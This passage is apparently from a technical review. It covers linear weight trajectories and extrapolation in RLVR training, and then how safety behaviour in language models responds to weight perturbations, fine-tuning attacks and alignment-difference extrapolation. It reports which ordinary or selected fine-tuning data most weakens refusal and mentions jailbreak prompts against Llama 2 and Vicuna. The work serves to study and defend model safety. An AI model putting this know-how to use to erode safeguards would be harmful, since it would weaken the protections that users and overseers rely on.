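*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* compares one SFT run with 12 RLVR runs, which cover three algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Across the RLVR runs, the median R² per weight ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, and the share of weights with an R² above 0.7 ranged from 70 to 82%. In the SFT run, the median was 0.43, and 26% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. These figures exclude weights that never changed, which can be most of the weights in reinforcement learning.

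The RLVR values are well above 0.44, so they are good evidence that the weights drift steadily. The contrast with SFT is harder to interpret because the SFT run used a different model and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the usual rate in the RLVR runs. At such a high rate, weights are more likely to slow down or reverse direction before the run ends.

The models' outputs also changed steadily. The researchers had the base model write solutions to competition problems, then tracked the log-probability of every token in those solutions. The median R² per token was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while most tokens in calculations hardly changed. Steady changes in the weights don't guarantee steady changes in the outputs, because each layer multiplies its weights by its inputs. If the weights and inputs both change in proportion to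 time, their product includes a term that grows with time squared. This term was negligible in the layer they examined.

The correlation between single gradients and the main direction of movement was below 0.03, but the noise averages out over many steps. If each step has a cosine of 0.03 with a fixed direction and the rest of the step is independent noise, the total change after 1,000 steps has a cosine of 0.69 with that direction.

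### Why the paths might be straight

The researchers tested three simple explanations and rejected them:

- Small changes to the weights. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, and so did a run with ten times the usual learning rate.
- The AdamW optimizer, whose running averages might smooth the path. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the median was still 0.81.
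- Earlier SFT, which might leave the model in an unusually flat region. A run that started directly from a base model had the highest median of all, 0.87.

They attribute the straightness mainly to noise. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalises sensible steps in failed solutions and can reward mistakes that the model later corrects. Over many answers these errors largely cancel, leaving the patterns that succeed most often.

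To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of some tokens' losses. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell again with still more noise. This supports their account, but the rise could have another cause. Reversing some signs also shrinks the average gradient, so the model learns more slowly and has less time to level off, which would make its path straighter.

They also prove a theorem for a simplified version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it scores above the group's average. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the model is right with probability $p$. The gradient of the objective is then

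$$g(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(R-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own answers is always zero, so the $-p$ term disappears and only correct answers contribute. At the start checkpoint the gradient is exactly

$$g(\theta_0)=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R,$$

where $v_R$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}$ over the correct answers that the untrained model already gives. The theorem assumes lazy training, in which these log-probability gradients barely change. It shows that the gradient then stays close to a multiple of the fixed vector $v_R$:

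$$\left\lVert g(\theta)-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R\right\rVert\;\le\;\frac{(\lVert K_S\rVert+2\kappa)\,\lVert\delta\rVert+2CL\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad \delta=\theta-\theta_0.$$

Here $K_S$ measures how much the log-probability gradients differ among correct answers, $\kappa$ limits how fast they change as the weights move, $L$ is their maximum length, and $C$ is a constant that depends on curvature.

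The theorem concerns the exact gradient, so it doesn't explain why noise would help. It also guarantees a nearly fixed direction only while $\delta$ is small, which is close to the explanation the experiments were meant to rule out. The approximation can fail quickly. When a model that chooses between one right and one wrong answer improves its success rate from 50 to 80%, the multiple of $v_R$ doubles in length, from 0.5 to 1, but the true gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

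### Forecasting checkpoints with RELEX

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* introduces RELEX, which forecasts a late checkpoint from the first part of a run. It treats each weight tensor (one table of weights, such as a matrix in an attention layer) separately:

1. Subtract the tensor's starting values from its values at every observed step, and write each difference as one long row of numbers.
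2. Stack the rows and use singular value decomposition to find $v$, the direction of length 1 that captures as much of the movement as possible.
3. Compute how far the tensor had moved along $v$ at each step $t$. This coefficient is $c_t=\Delta\theta_t\cdot v$.
4. Fit a line $c(t)=at+b$ and extend it to the target step $T$.
5. Set the tensor to its starting values plus $(aT+b)\,v$.

Suppose a tensor has two weights and its differences after steps 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0.3), (2, −0.3) and (3, 0.3). The first weight grows steadily while the second only fluctuates. The main direction is about (1.00, 0.04), and the forecast for step 6 is (5.99, 0.26). Doubling the last difference instead gives (6, 0.6), because it doubles the fluctuation too.

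The experiments used three Qwen models trained with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps. Every extrapolation method could use only the first 15% of the steps, or 20% for the largest model. The averages below cover MATH and five mathematics competitions:

| Method | 1.5B: MATH | 1.5B: average | 4B: MATH | 4B: average | 8B: MATH | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 | 19.1 | 64.0 | 26.2 | 73.9 | 30.8 |
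| Full training | 71.5 | 28.4 | 85.5 | 42.3 | 88.5 | 47.1 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 27.2 | 82.7 | 39.8 | 85.5 | 41.7 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 26.3 | 80.7 | 36.6 | 85.0 | 41.5 |
| Output extrapolation | 64.9 | 25.0 | 79.2 | 36.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4 | 28.3 | 82.8 | 40.3 | 87.2 | 43.7 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 30.0 | 85.6 | 43.0 | 87.4 | 46.2 |

RELEX roughly matched full training on all three models, but most of the improvement came early. For the smallest model, the forecast for step 100, based on 75 observed steps, scored 67.8% on MATH, and extending it to step 500 added only 3.8 points.

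Much of this success doesn't depend on finding a main direction. Fitting a separate line to every weight still gave the smallest model a score of 70.7%. Using five or ten directions per tensor gave similar results, which suggests the extra directions added mostly noise.

When a cubic polynomial was fitted to the coefficient, accuracy fell from 66.9% at step 100 to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300. Small errors in a cubic term grow quickly. A cubic term that supplies 1% of the coefficient at step 75 is about 45% as large as the linear part by step 500. A small neural network did about as well as a line, with 72.1% accuracy at step 500.

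Longer forecasts were unreliable. After observing 50 steps of the largest model, RELEX scored 84.7% at step 500, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000. For the middle model, accuracy at step 1,000 fell from 73.6% with 75 observed steps to 50.9% with 125. These results suggest that the main direction changes during training, at least in some models.

Even the forecasts that were accurate about scores didn't predict the actual weights. The smallest model's forecast for step 500 scored 71.6%, but its weight change had an average cosine of only 0.35 with the real change and averaged 2.7 times its length. Multiplying these averages suggests that the forecast moved about 95% as far as real training in the real direction, and about 2.5 times as far as real training at right angles to it. The sideways movement did little harm to mathematics scores, but it could have affected untested behaviours.

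### Why the R² values differ so much

For most tensors, the RELEX coefficient followed a line with an R² above 0.98. This may be weaker evidence than the 0.7 to 0.9 for single weights, because singular value decomposition picks the direction to fit the path, so even random movement looks orderly along it. If a tensor with very many weights moved purely at random, the best direction would capture about 81% of its total squared movement. The coefficient along that direction would follow a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. The accuracy of the forecasts is therefore better evidence of a useful drift than the R² is.

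Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, also report linear behaviour, but in a different quantity. They decompose the change in each weight matrix at a single checkpoint:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The leading part, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$, is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. RELEX's main direction has rank 1 in the different sense that the tensor keeps moving along it. The direction itself doesn't have to be a rank-1 matrix.

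Their method, AlphaRL, finds a linear relationship between the leading part and the model's accuracy, then uses it to compute the update for a higher accuracy. After 40% of a GRPO run on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the computed update raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.3 to 49.4, compared with 51.5 after full training. Their average R² of 0.914 measures how well $u_1$ predicts accuracy, not how steadily the weights change over time. On a perfectly straight path $u_1$ wouldn't change at all, so the smooth movement they found in it means the direction was gradually turning.

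In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude that many parameters don't move linearly. They fitted lines to the leading rank-1 parts at ten checkpoints and tested them on the next five. For more than half of the parameters, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted the five new values worse than their average did.

This is a much stricter test than fitting a line to data that one already has. Suppose a coefficient rises from 11 to 15 over the five new checkpoints, and the line predicts a rise from 9 to 13. The slope is exactly right, but R² is −1. The four results can therefore all be true at once:

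| What the researchers tracked | How they computed R² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight that changed | Line over time, same checkpoints | Medians of 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Position along one direction per tensor (RELEX) | Line over time, same checkpoints | Above 0.98 for most tensors |
| Leading vector of each matrix's change (AlphaRL) | Accuracy as a linear function of the vector | Average of 0.914 |
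| Leading rank-1 part of each matrix's change (NExt) | Line over time, tested on later checkpoints | Below 0 for more than half |

### Extrapolating and then training again

The papers disagree about how useful linear extrapolation is. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* reports that extrapolating from the first 300 steps gave the best AIME 2024 score at step 900, which means adding the observed weight difference two more times. It recommends leaving out the first 20 to 30% of the training budget when computing the direction, because early training is less stable.

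To go further, the researchers alternated between training and extrapolation, which they call periodic re-grounding. In one schedule, they trained for 20 steps, extrapolated the change by another 100 steps, then trained again from there. The model scored above 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real training steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, a reported 6.1-fold speedup. The speedup was smaller for higher scores. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps with a more cautious schedule, a 1.6-fold speedup.

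Raising the learning rate tenfold instead of extrapolating amplified the noise in each gradient along with the drift, and the AIME 2024 score dropped from 42% to 32%. Extrapolation amplifies a direction only after 20 steps have averaged out some of the noise, and the next round of training can correct an overshoot.

Chen and colleagues found less benefit from extrapolating weights along a straight line. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 250 steps of ordinary training gave an average of 23.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. Linear extrapolation of all the weights, with the same number of steps, gave 22.7%, and AlphaRL gave 21.6%. Their own method, NExt, reached 24.2%, slightly above the 24.0% from 400 steps of ordinary training.

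NExt trains for 150 steps with LoRA, which makes the leading rank-1 part of each update more dominant. A small neural network learns from the saved checkpoints how that part changes over 50 steps. NExt multiplies the network's prediction for the next 50 steps by 1.5, adds it to the weights and trains for another 100 steps. The procedure takes 37.5% fewer training steps than the 400-step run. The experiments differ in models, learning rates and schedules, so they don't show whether curved paths are common or linear extrapolation was a poor fit for these runs.

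The evidence on extrapolating outputs instead of weights is mixed too. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* extended the change in logits and beat standard training on all four benchmarks. Scores rose from 41.9% to 44.6% on AIME 2024 and from 17.9% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The researchers suggest that extrapolation continues an earlier improvement while avoiding the damage late training can do, such as entropy collapse, in which a model becomes so confident that it stops trying different answers.

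In the RELEX comparison, however, output extrapolation was the weakest method on MATH for all three models. One possible reason is that those forecasts started from only 15 or 20% of the run and so needed large coefficients, which amplify the noise in rare tokens' log-ratios. Weight extrapolation also produces one ordinary model that developers can train further.

### What carries over to preference training

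Like RLVR, preference training with DPO gives one signal for a whole answer, so if noisy credit assignment straightens the weight path in RLVR, it might do so in DPO too. But DPO reuses a fixed set of preference pairs and gives less weight to those the model has already learned, which can change the gradient's direction even when the underlying model is linear.

Cai and colleagues directly compared DAPO (a variant of GRPO), DPO and SFT by keeping only the leading rank-1 part of each matrix's change and scaling it up to the length of the full change. On 500 MATH problems, the DAPO version kept all of the trained model's accuracy, the DPO version, trained on mathematics pairs, kept 62%, and the SFT version kept 2.5%. These are shares of total accuracy, not of the gain from training, so the DPO version may well have been worse than the base model. The test also put DPO at a disadvantage, because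 its changes were about 80 times as long as DAPO's.

Learned rewards are another reason for the path to bend. In the earlier example, a prompt has a good answer worth 1, a poor one worth 0 and a rare flawed answer that the reward model scores 3. At the start, the reward gradient with respect to the answers' logits is 0.24 for the good answer and 0.02 for the flawed one. After training to the optimum with $\beta=1$, it is 0.03 for the good answer and 0.20 for the flawed one. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.67. A program that checks answers can also make mistakes, but a reward model usually makes many more that training can exploit. The study of the 12 RLVR runs leaves open whether training with learned rewards follows equally straight paths.

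Even a straight path need not follow the gradient, because Adam divides each weight's update by a measure of gradient size that includes noise. Suppose one weight has an average gradient of 1 with noise of 10, and another has an average of 0.1 with noise of 0.1. Adam moves them in proportion to about 0.10 and 0.71, so the path's cosine similarity with the average gradient is only 0.24. Moving in this direction still improves the trained objective, but the direction would be a poor guide to which weights matter most.

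A high R² also does not show that further movement will help. The run with ten times the normal learning rate had a median R² of 0.84, about the same as the normal run, but scored 10 points lower on AIME 2024. The researchers also found that paths become less straight near entropy collapse. They don't know whether this happens before the collapse, in which case it could serve as a warning, or only after the collapse has begun.

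## Flat regions, sudden drops and curvature in safety behaviour

Moving in a straight line through weight space helps only while the desired objective keeps increasing. The extrapolation experiments suggest that general answer quality is often still increasing when preference training ends. Refusal of harmful requests may not be, because a well-aligned model already refuses almost all of them, so there may be no slope left to estimate.

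### A zero gradient at the aligned model

Suppose $\Omega$ measures how well a model handles harmful requests, and the end checkpoint maximises it. Then $\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)$ is zero, and so is the first-order estimate of the gain from extrapolation, $\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$. Any other direction would give the same estimate, and the cosine between the difference and the gradient isn't even defined. What happens along the line depends on the second-order term:

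$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)-\Omega(\theta_1)\approx-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}M\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $M$ is minus the Hessian of $\Omega$ at $\theta_1$. At a maximum the right-hand side can't be positive. Extrapolation then lowers $\Omega$ or, to second order, leaves it unchanged.

The slope can be close to zero on a plateau as well as at a peak, but a plateau is less dangerous. If $\Omega$ counts only refusals of harmful requests, it levels off as refusal becomes nearly certain. A model whose log-odds of refusing are 8 already gives refusal a log-probability of −0.0003, so raising the log-odds to 12 adds almost nothing to $\Omega$ but does no harm.

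If $\Omega$ also scores the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it has a peak. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the log-odds of refusing a harmful request to $2+\theta$ and the log-odds of answering a harmless one to $2-\theta$, and $\Omega$ is the sum of the two log-probabilities. At $\theta=0$ the model handles each request correctly 88% of the time, and $\Omega$ is −0.25 with zero slope. At $\theta=1$ the model refuses the harmful request 95% of the time but answers the harmless one only 73% of the time, and $\Omega$ falls to −0.36.

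In this example, the log-probability of refusing still has a slope of 0.12 at $\theta=0$, but the slope of the other term cancels it. A model can therefore be at the optimum of its combined objective and still have a nonzero gradient for refusal alone. Preference training combines many aims, and a KL penalty can stop it early, so we can't assume the refusal gradient is zero just because training has finished.

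### Scores that hide movement

Developers usually measure refusal by counting answers, and a count can stay constant while the probabilities behind it change.

Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusing range from 4 to 5 across 80 harmful requests, and that moving one unit in some direction lowers them all by 1. After three units, the probability of refusing has fallen from at least 98% to between 73% and 88%. If the model always chooses the more likely response, its refusal rate is still 100%. The rate then falls to zero between four and five units. The refusal rate stays flat and then drops suddenly even though the log-odds fall steadily.

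The shape of the drop depends on how similar the log-odds are. If the log-odds of a correct answer on a knowledge test are spread evenly from 0 to 5 across questions, each unit of the same movement makes a fifth of the originally correct answers wrong, so the score declines steadily.

The gradient of such a count is zero on the flat stretches and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no information about direction. The log-odds do have a useful gradient, so whether a first-order estimate is informative about safety can depend on which of the two we use as $\Omega$.

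### The safety basin

Real models show this flat stretch and sudden drop. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and moved the weights in random directions. They rescaled each direction so that its length in every layer matched that of the layer's own weights, then added or subtracted up to half of it. At each point they sent the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for refusal phrases.

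All four models stayed about as safe as before within some distance of their original weights, but safety dropped very sharply beyond that distance. The researchers called the safe region a safety basin. They found the same shape with a second set of requests, and when they used a classifier model instead of a phrase search to judge the answers. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

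Llama 2 remained fluent until the perturbation exceeded about 0.4, so a breakdown in language doesn't fully explain the drop in safety. At −0.25 it could still solve a simple arithmetic problem but complied with a harmful request, while at +0.25 it still refused. The edge of the basin was therefore closer in the negative direction.

On three subjects from the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 2's scores changed more gradually and didn't always peak at the original weights. In foreign policy, the model scored slightly higher after a perturbation of 0.15. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

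Contrary to the earlier study, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too when they had models generate answers and marked each one right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score stayed at 0.84 as they increased a random perturbation from 0 to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at a perturbation of 0.004, then to 0.11 at 0.0055. When they measured likelihoods instead, the curves were smooth. They attribute the disagreement mainly to this choice of measure.

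This supports the idea that thresholds produce much of the basin shape. Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds aren't the whole explanation, because inside the basin the model often rewords its solution and still reaches the correct answer. But a right-or-wrong score is a threshold on the final answer, so thresholds could still be the whole explanation. Basins widened with model size, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, didn't clearly have one.

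### What random directions leave out

We can learn little about a checkpoint difference from a wide basin in random directions. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is close to zero even when the gradient is large. Chen and colleagues similarly say of their own plots that directions that reduce the loss still exist at a trained model but are too rare for random sampling to find.

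They also used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, and a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between this direction and random ones. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one, while the direction from fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset had a narrower basin.

Their theory shows how little the random basin guarantees. Let $\bar S(\theta)$ be the average safety score, from 0 to 1, after adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. For any change $\delta$ in the weights, in whatever direction,

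$$\bar S(\theta+\delta)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta)\big)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they found that $\bar S$ was at least 0.9 with $\sigma=0.003$. Noise of that size moves 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250. But the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 after a deliberate move of only 0.0038, which is about 65,000 times shorter. The DPO difference that Zheng and colleagues measured in a Zephyr model had a length of 0.0357, and for a move that long the guarantee would be practically zero.

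The most relevant plot by Peng and colleagues follows the straight line from the Llama 2 base model to its chat version, which is the direction of a checkpoint difference. Safety was also flat along this line near the chat model, so the measured slope of the refusal rate at $\theta_1$ was about zero, even though the full difference had made the model much safer. That difference also includes the effect of SFT.

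Some of their other results show that an aligned model isn't always at a maximum of safety and can be closer to a minimum. They tested adversarial prompts that other researchers had designed to get past the safeguards of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Small random changes to the weights often made the models much safer against these prompts, as one would expect if the prompts exploit the exact weights of the original model. Vicuna without its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also became safer after slight perturbations.

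A model's basin can also shrink long before its refusal rate collapses. Peng and colleagues' VISAGE score is the average share of harmful requests that randomly perturbed versions of the model refuse. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples. The VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. VISAGE fell to 48.8 when they chose the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, but only to 65.5 when they chose examples near the median gradient. They note that VISAGE isn't differentiable, so it can't supply the missing gradient either.

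### Longer along the alignment difference

Safety basins don't have the same width in every direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, took the difference between a chat model and its base model as the alignment direction, and compared it with the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. They measured how far they could move each model before it became unsafe:

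| Model | Along the alignment difference | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They describe the result as a narrow safety basin, long in the alignment direction and narrow across it. The basin's length is well supported in all three models, but the claim that it is narrow across the alignment direction is too broad. Almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment difference, and in earlier experiments, models tolerated large random moves. The basin therefore can't be narrow in most directions across the difference, although it is narrow in some, including the harmful one.

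The long range suggests that a moderate step along the difference won't suddenly destroy refusal, which is useful evidence for extrapolation. But it doesn't show that the step improves refusal. Extrapolation needs a positive slope, and a score that stays constant over a long distance has a slope of zero. The distance measure also ignores the sign of the movement, so it doesn't distinguish moving past the chat model from moving back towards the base model.

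Yang and colleagues used the asymmetry to protect models during later fine-tuning. If $C_\perp$ removes the part of a weight change $\Delta W$ that lies along the alignment direction, their training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert C_\perp\Delta W\rVert^2.$$

They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 news classification examples, after replacing a tenth of them with harmful ones. With ordinary training, 17.6% of the model's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 4.0% with the penalty. Accuracy on the news task was 84.3% in both cases. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead didn't help.

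This comparison is less informative than it seems, because a general penalty on distance that ignores the alignment direction might have worked nearly as well. If the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, nearly all of any update lies at right angles to it. The first penalty then limits the total distance the model moves, while the second barely limits the update.

Better evidence that something useful still increases along the difference comes from Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 preference pairs until none of their harmful test requests succeeded. They then extrapolated the leading part of the weight difference with $\alpha=1.25$. The refusal rate had no room to rise, so they looked for a benefit by fine-tuning the model afterwards:

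| Later fine-tuning data | Harmful requests that succeed, without extrapolation | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% |

The earlier example with 80 requests shows how this can happen. Suppose extrapolation raises the log-odds of refusing from between 4 and 5 to between 6 and 7.5, and later fine-tuning lowers them by 5.5 for every request in both models. The extrapolated model still refuses every request, while the original model refuses none. The two models had the same refusal rate before fine-tuning, but the extrapolated model's log-odds were further above zero.

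Perin and colleagues plotted safety in the plane containing the extrapolation direction and an average fine-tuning direction. The original model was in a narrow valley, and extrapolation moved it to a flatter area. This is consistent with the log-odds still rising at $\theta_1$ even though the refusal rate was not, but they didn't measure the log-odds directly.

Extrapolation didn't always help. For a model aligned with only 22,500 pairs, it raised the success rate of one fine-tuning attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. Extrapolating too far also produced meaningless text. For one Mistral model, $\alpha$ could be raised only to 0.5, and extrapolating the entire difference broke models sooner than extrapolating its leading part.

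### Curvature that bends training towards safety

Training on other tasks can degrade safety even when the gradient for safety is zero. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that curvature can steer such training towards the weights that safety depends on, even if the first steps avoid them.

They measure a behaviour by the average log-probability of ideal answers, and assume that the aligned model $\theta^*$ already gives each answer exactly its ideal probability. The gradient is then zero, and the loss from a small change $\delta=\theta-\theta^*$ is

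$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the behaviour's prompts and the model's own answers. It measures how strongly the answer probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. If a single weight sets the log-odds of refusing and the probability of refusing is $p$, then $F$ is the single number $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p=0.9999$, so when the model is very confident in refusing, the refusal probability is locally almost flat.

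The assumption defines the aligned model as ideal, so it oddly counts every change in the model's probabilities as a loss. If the model refuses a request 90% of the time, a rise to 99% counts as a loss of 0.14, the same as a fall to about 67%. The paper's weaker assumption still implies a zero gradient, since otherwise a small step uphill would contradict it.

If only a few directions have large Fisher values, random updates should be almost harmless. With 100 sensitive directions among 7 billion, a random update has on average only about 0.000001% of its squared length in them. This explains why models tolerate random perturbations, but it fails to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Springer and colleagues propose that this happens under three conditions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at $\theta^*$, $\nabla g$ its Hessian, and $P$ the projection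 onto the $d$ most sensitive directions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Initial orthogonality: the new task's gradient hardly points into the sensitive directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards them as training proceeds, so $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$.

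They call the combination the alignment instability condition. To see what it implies, they let training follow the gradient in infinitely small steps for a time $t$, which corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights then move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

This is the same expansion that describes how a sum of gradients drifts away from the first gradient. Under the second condition, the first term barely enters the sensitive directions. Under the third, the second term does, so movement into them grows with $t^2$. The loss grows with the square of that movement, which gives

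$$\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16. Together with a threshold, this could make safety seem to fail suddenly after changing little at first.

### A case with two weights

Let the new task's loss be $L=w_1+0.2\,w_1w_2$ and the safety loss be $50w_2^2$. The aligned model is at (0, 0), where the task gradient is (1, 0). To first order, training changes only $w_1$, so safety isn't affected.

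But the gradient for $w_2$ is $0.2w_1$, which becomes negative as soon as $w_1$ does. Since $w_1\approx-t$, the second weight grows at a rate of about $0.2t$ and reaches about $0.1t^2$, so the safety loss is about $0.5t^4$. The Fisher value is 100 and $\nabla g\,g$ is (0, 0.2), so $\gamma=\sqrt{100}\times0.2=2$, and $\gamma^2t^4/8$ is also $0.5t^4$.

The last column below adds a small initial overlap by changing the starting gradient to (1, −0.02):

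| Time t | w₂ without overlap | Safety loss without overlap | Safety loss with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

An overlap with a cosine of only 0.02 makes the early loss nine times as large, and each doubling of time multiplies the loss by 7 to 11 instead of 16. If the overlap has the opposite sign, $w_2$ falls and then returns to zero at $t=0.2$, where the safety loss is zero again. The fourth-power law therefore holds only if the initial orthogonality is very precise or enough time has passed for the curvature term to dominate.

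The general proof also has a gap, because it subtracts a remainder of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. The lower bound can then be negative, which is uninformative because KL divergence is never negative. The exponent can still be right in the special case where the first-order movement leaves all the relevant log-probabilities unchanged. They then start to change at order $t^2$, and the divergence grows as $t^4$ because it is approximately half the average squared change in log-probability. But in this case the coefficient also depends on the curvature of the log-probabilities, which $\gamma$ does not include and which could cancel some or all of the drift.

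A smaller problem is that the main text gives the law as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$ and the appendix as $\gamma^2t^4$. The appendix version follows from the definitions, because $\gamma$ already includes the curvature that $\lambda$ measures.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, using gradients from 100 safe answers, each compressed to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the first condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the small sample guaranteed part of this drop.

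They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
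| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper describes the loss of alignment as unavoidable, but LLaMA was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics than before.

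To connect harmfulness with geometry, the researchers computed an overlap score, $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, from the compressed weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the score was high for the openly harmful data and both kinds of bad advice, and much lower for the three ordinary datasets. So the final weight changes tended to lie in sensitive directions when safety declined most.

The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. An earlier method had used their gradients to pick them out as likely to weaken safety, and they did weaken it, but their overlap score was similar to that of harmless data. This matters because they are ordinary instructions, the kind of data the theory is meant to explain. The researchers suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the examples may be responsible. With LoRA, the overlap score didn't clearly track harmfulness. The researchers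 suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, or that its effects depend more on curvature than the score can show.

None of these experiments tests the second or third condition, because the researchers didn't measure whether the gradients began at right angles to the sensitive directions or whether curvature then turned them. They also scored each model only at the end of training, so they have no curve to compare with $t^4$. A high overlap score at the end could equally have come from a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the first step. In that case, the loss would grow as $t^2$ and the first-order estimate would have given a warning. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper or an independent test of the fourth-power law.

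## Whether the difference isolates safety

A checkpoint difference combines everything that alignment training changed, so moving a model along it to make the model safer may also change much else. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety can be separated from the rest. They treat the directions in which alignment training moved the weights as a safety subspace and restrict how later training can move the model within it.

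### Projecting later training onto the alignment difference

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. To get a more specific difference, they also fine-tuned base models only on answers labelled safe and subtracted the original weights from the result.

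If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions in the singular value decomposition of one matrix of the difference, then

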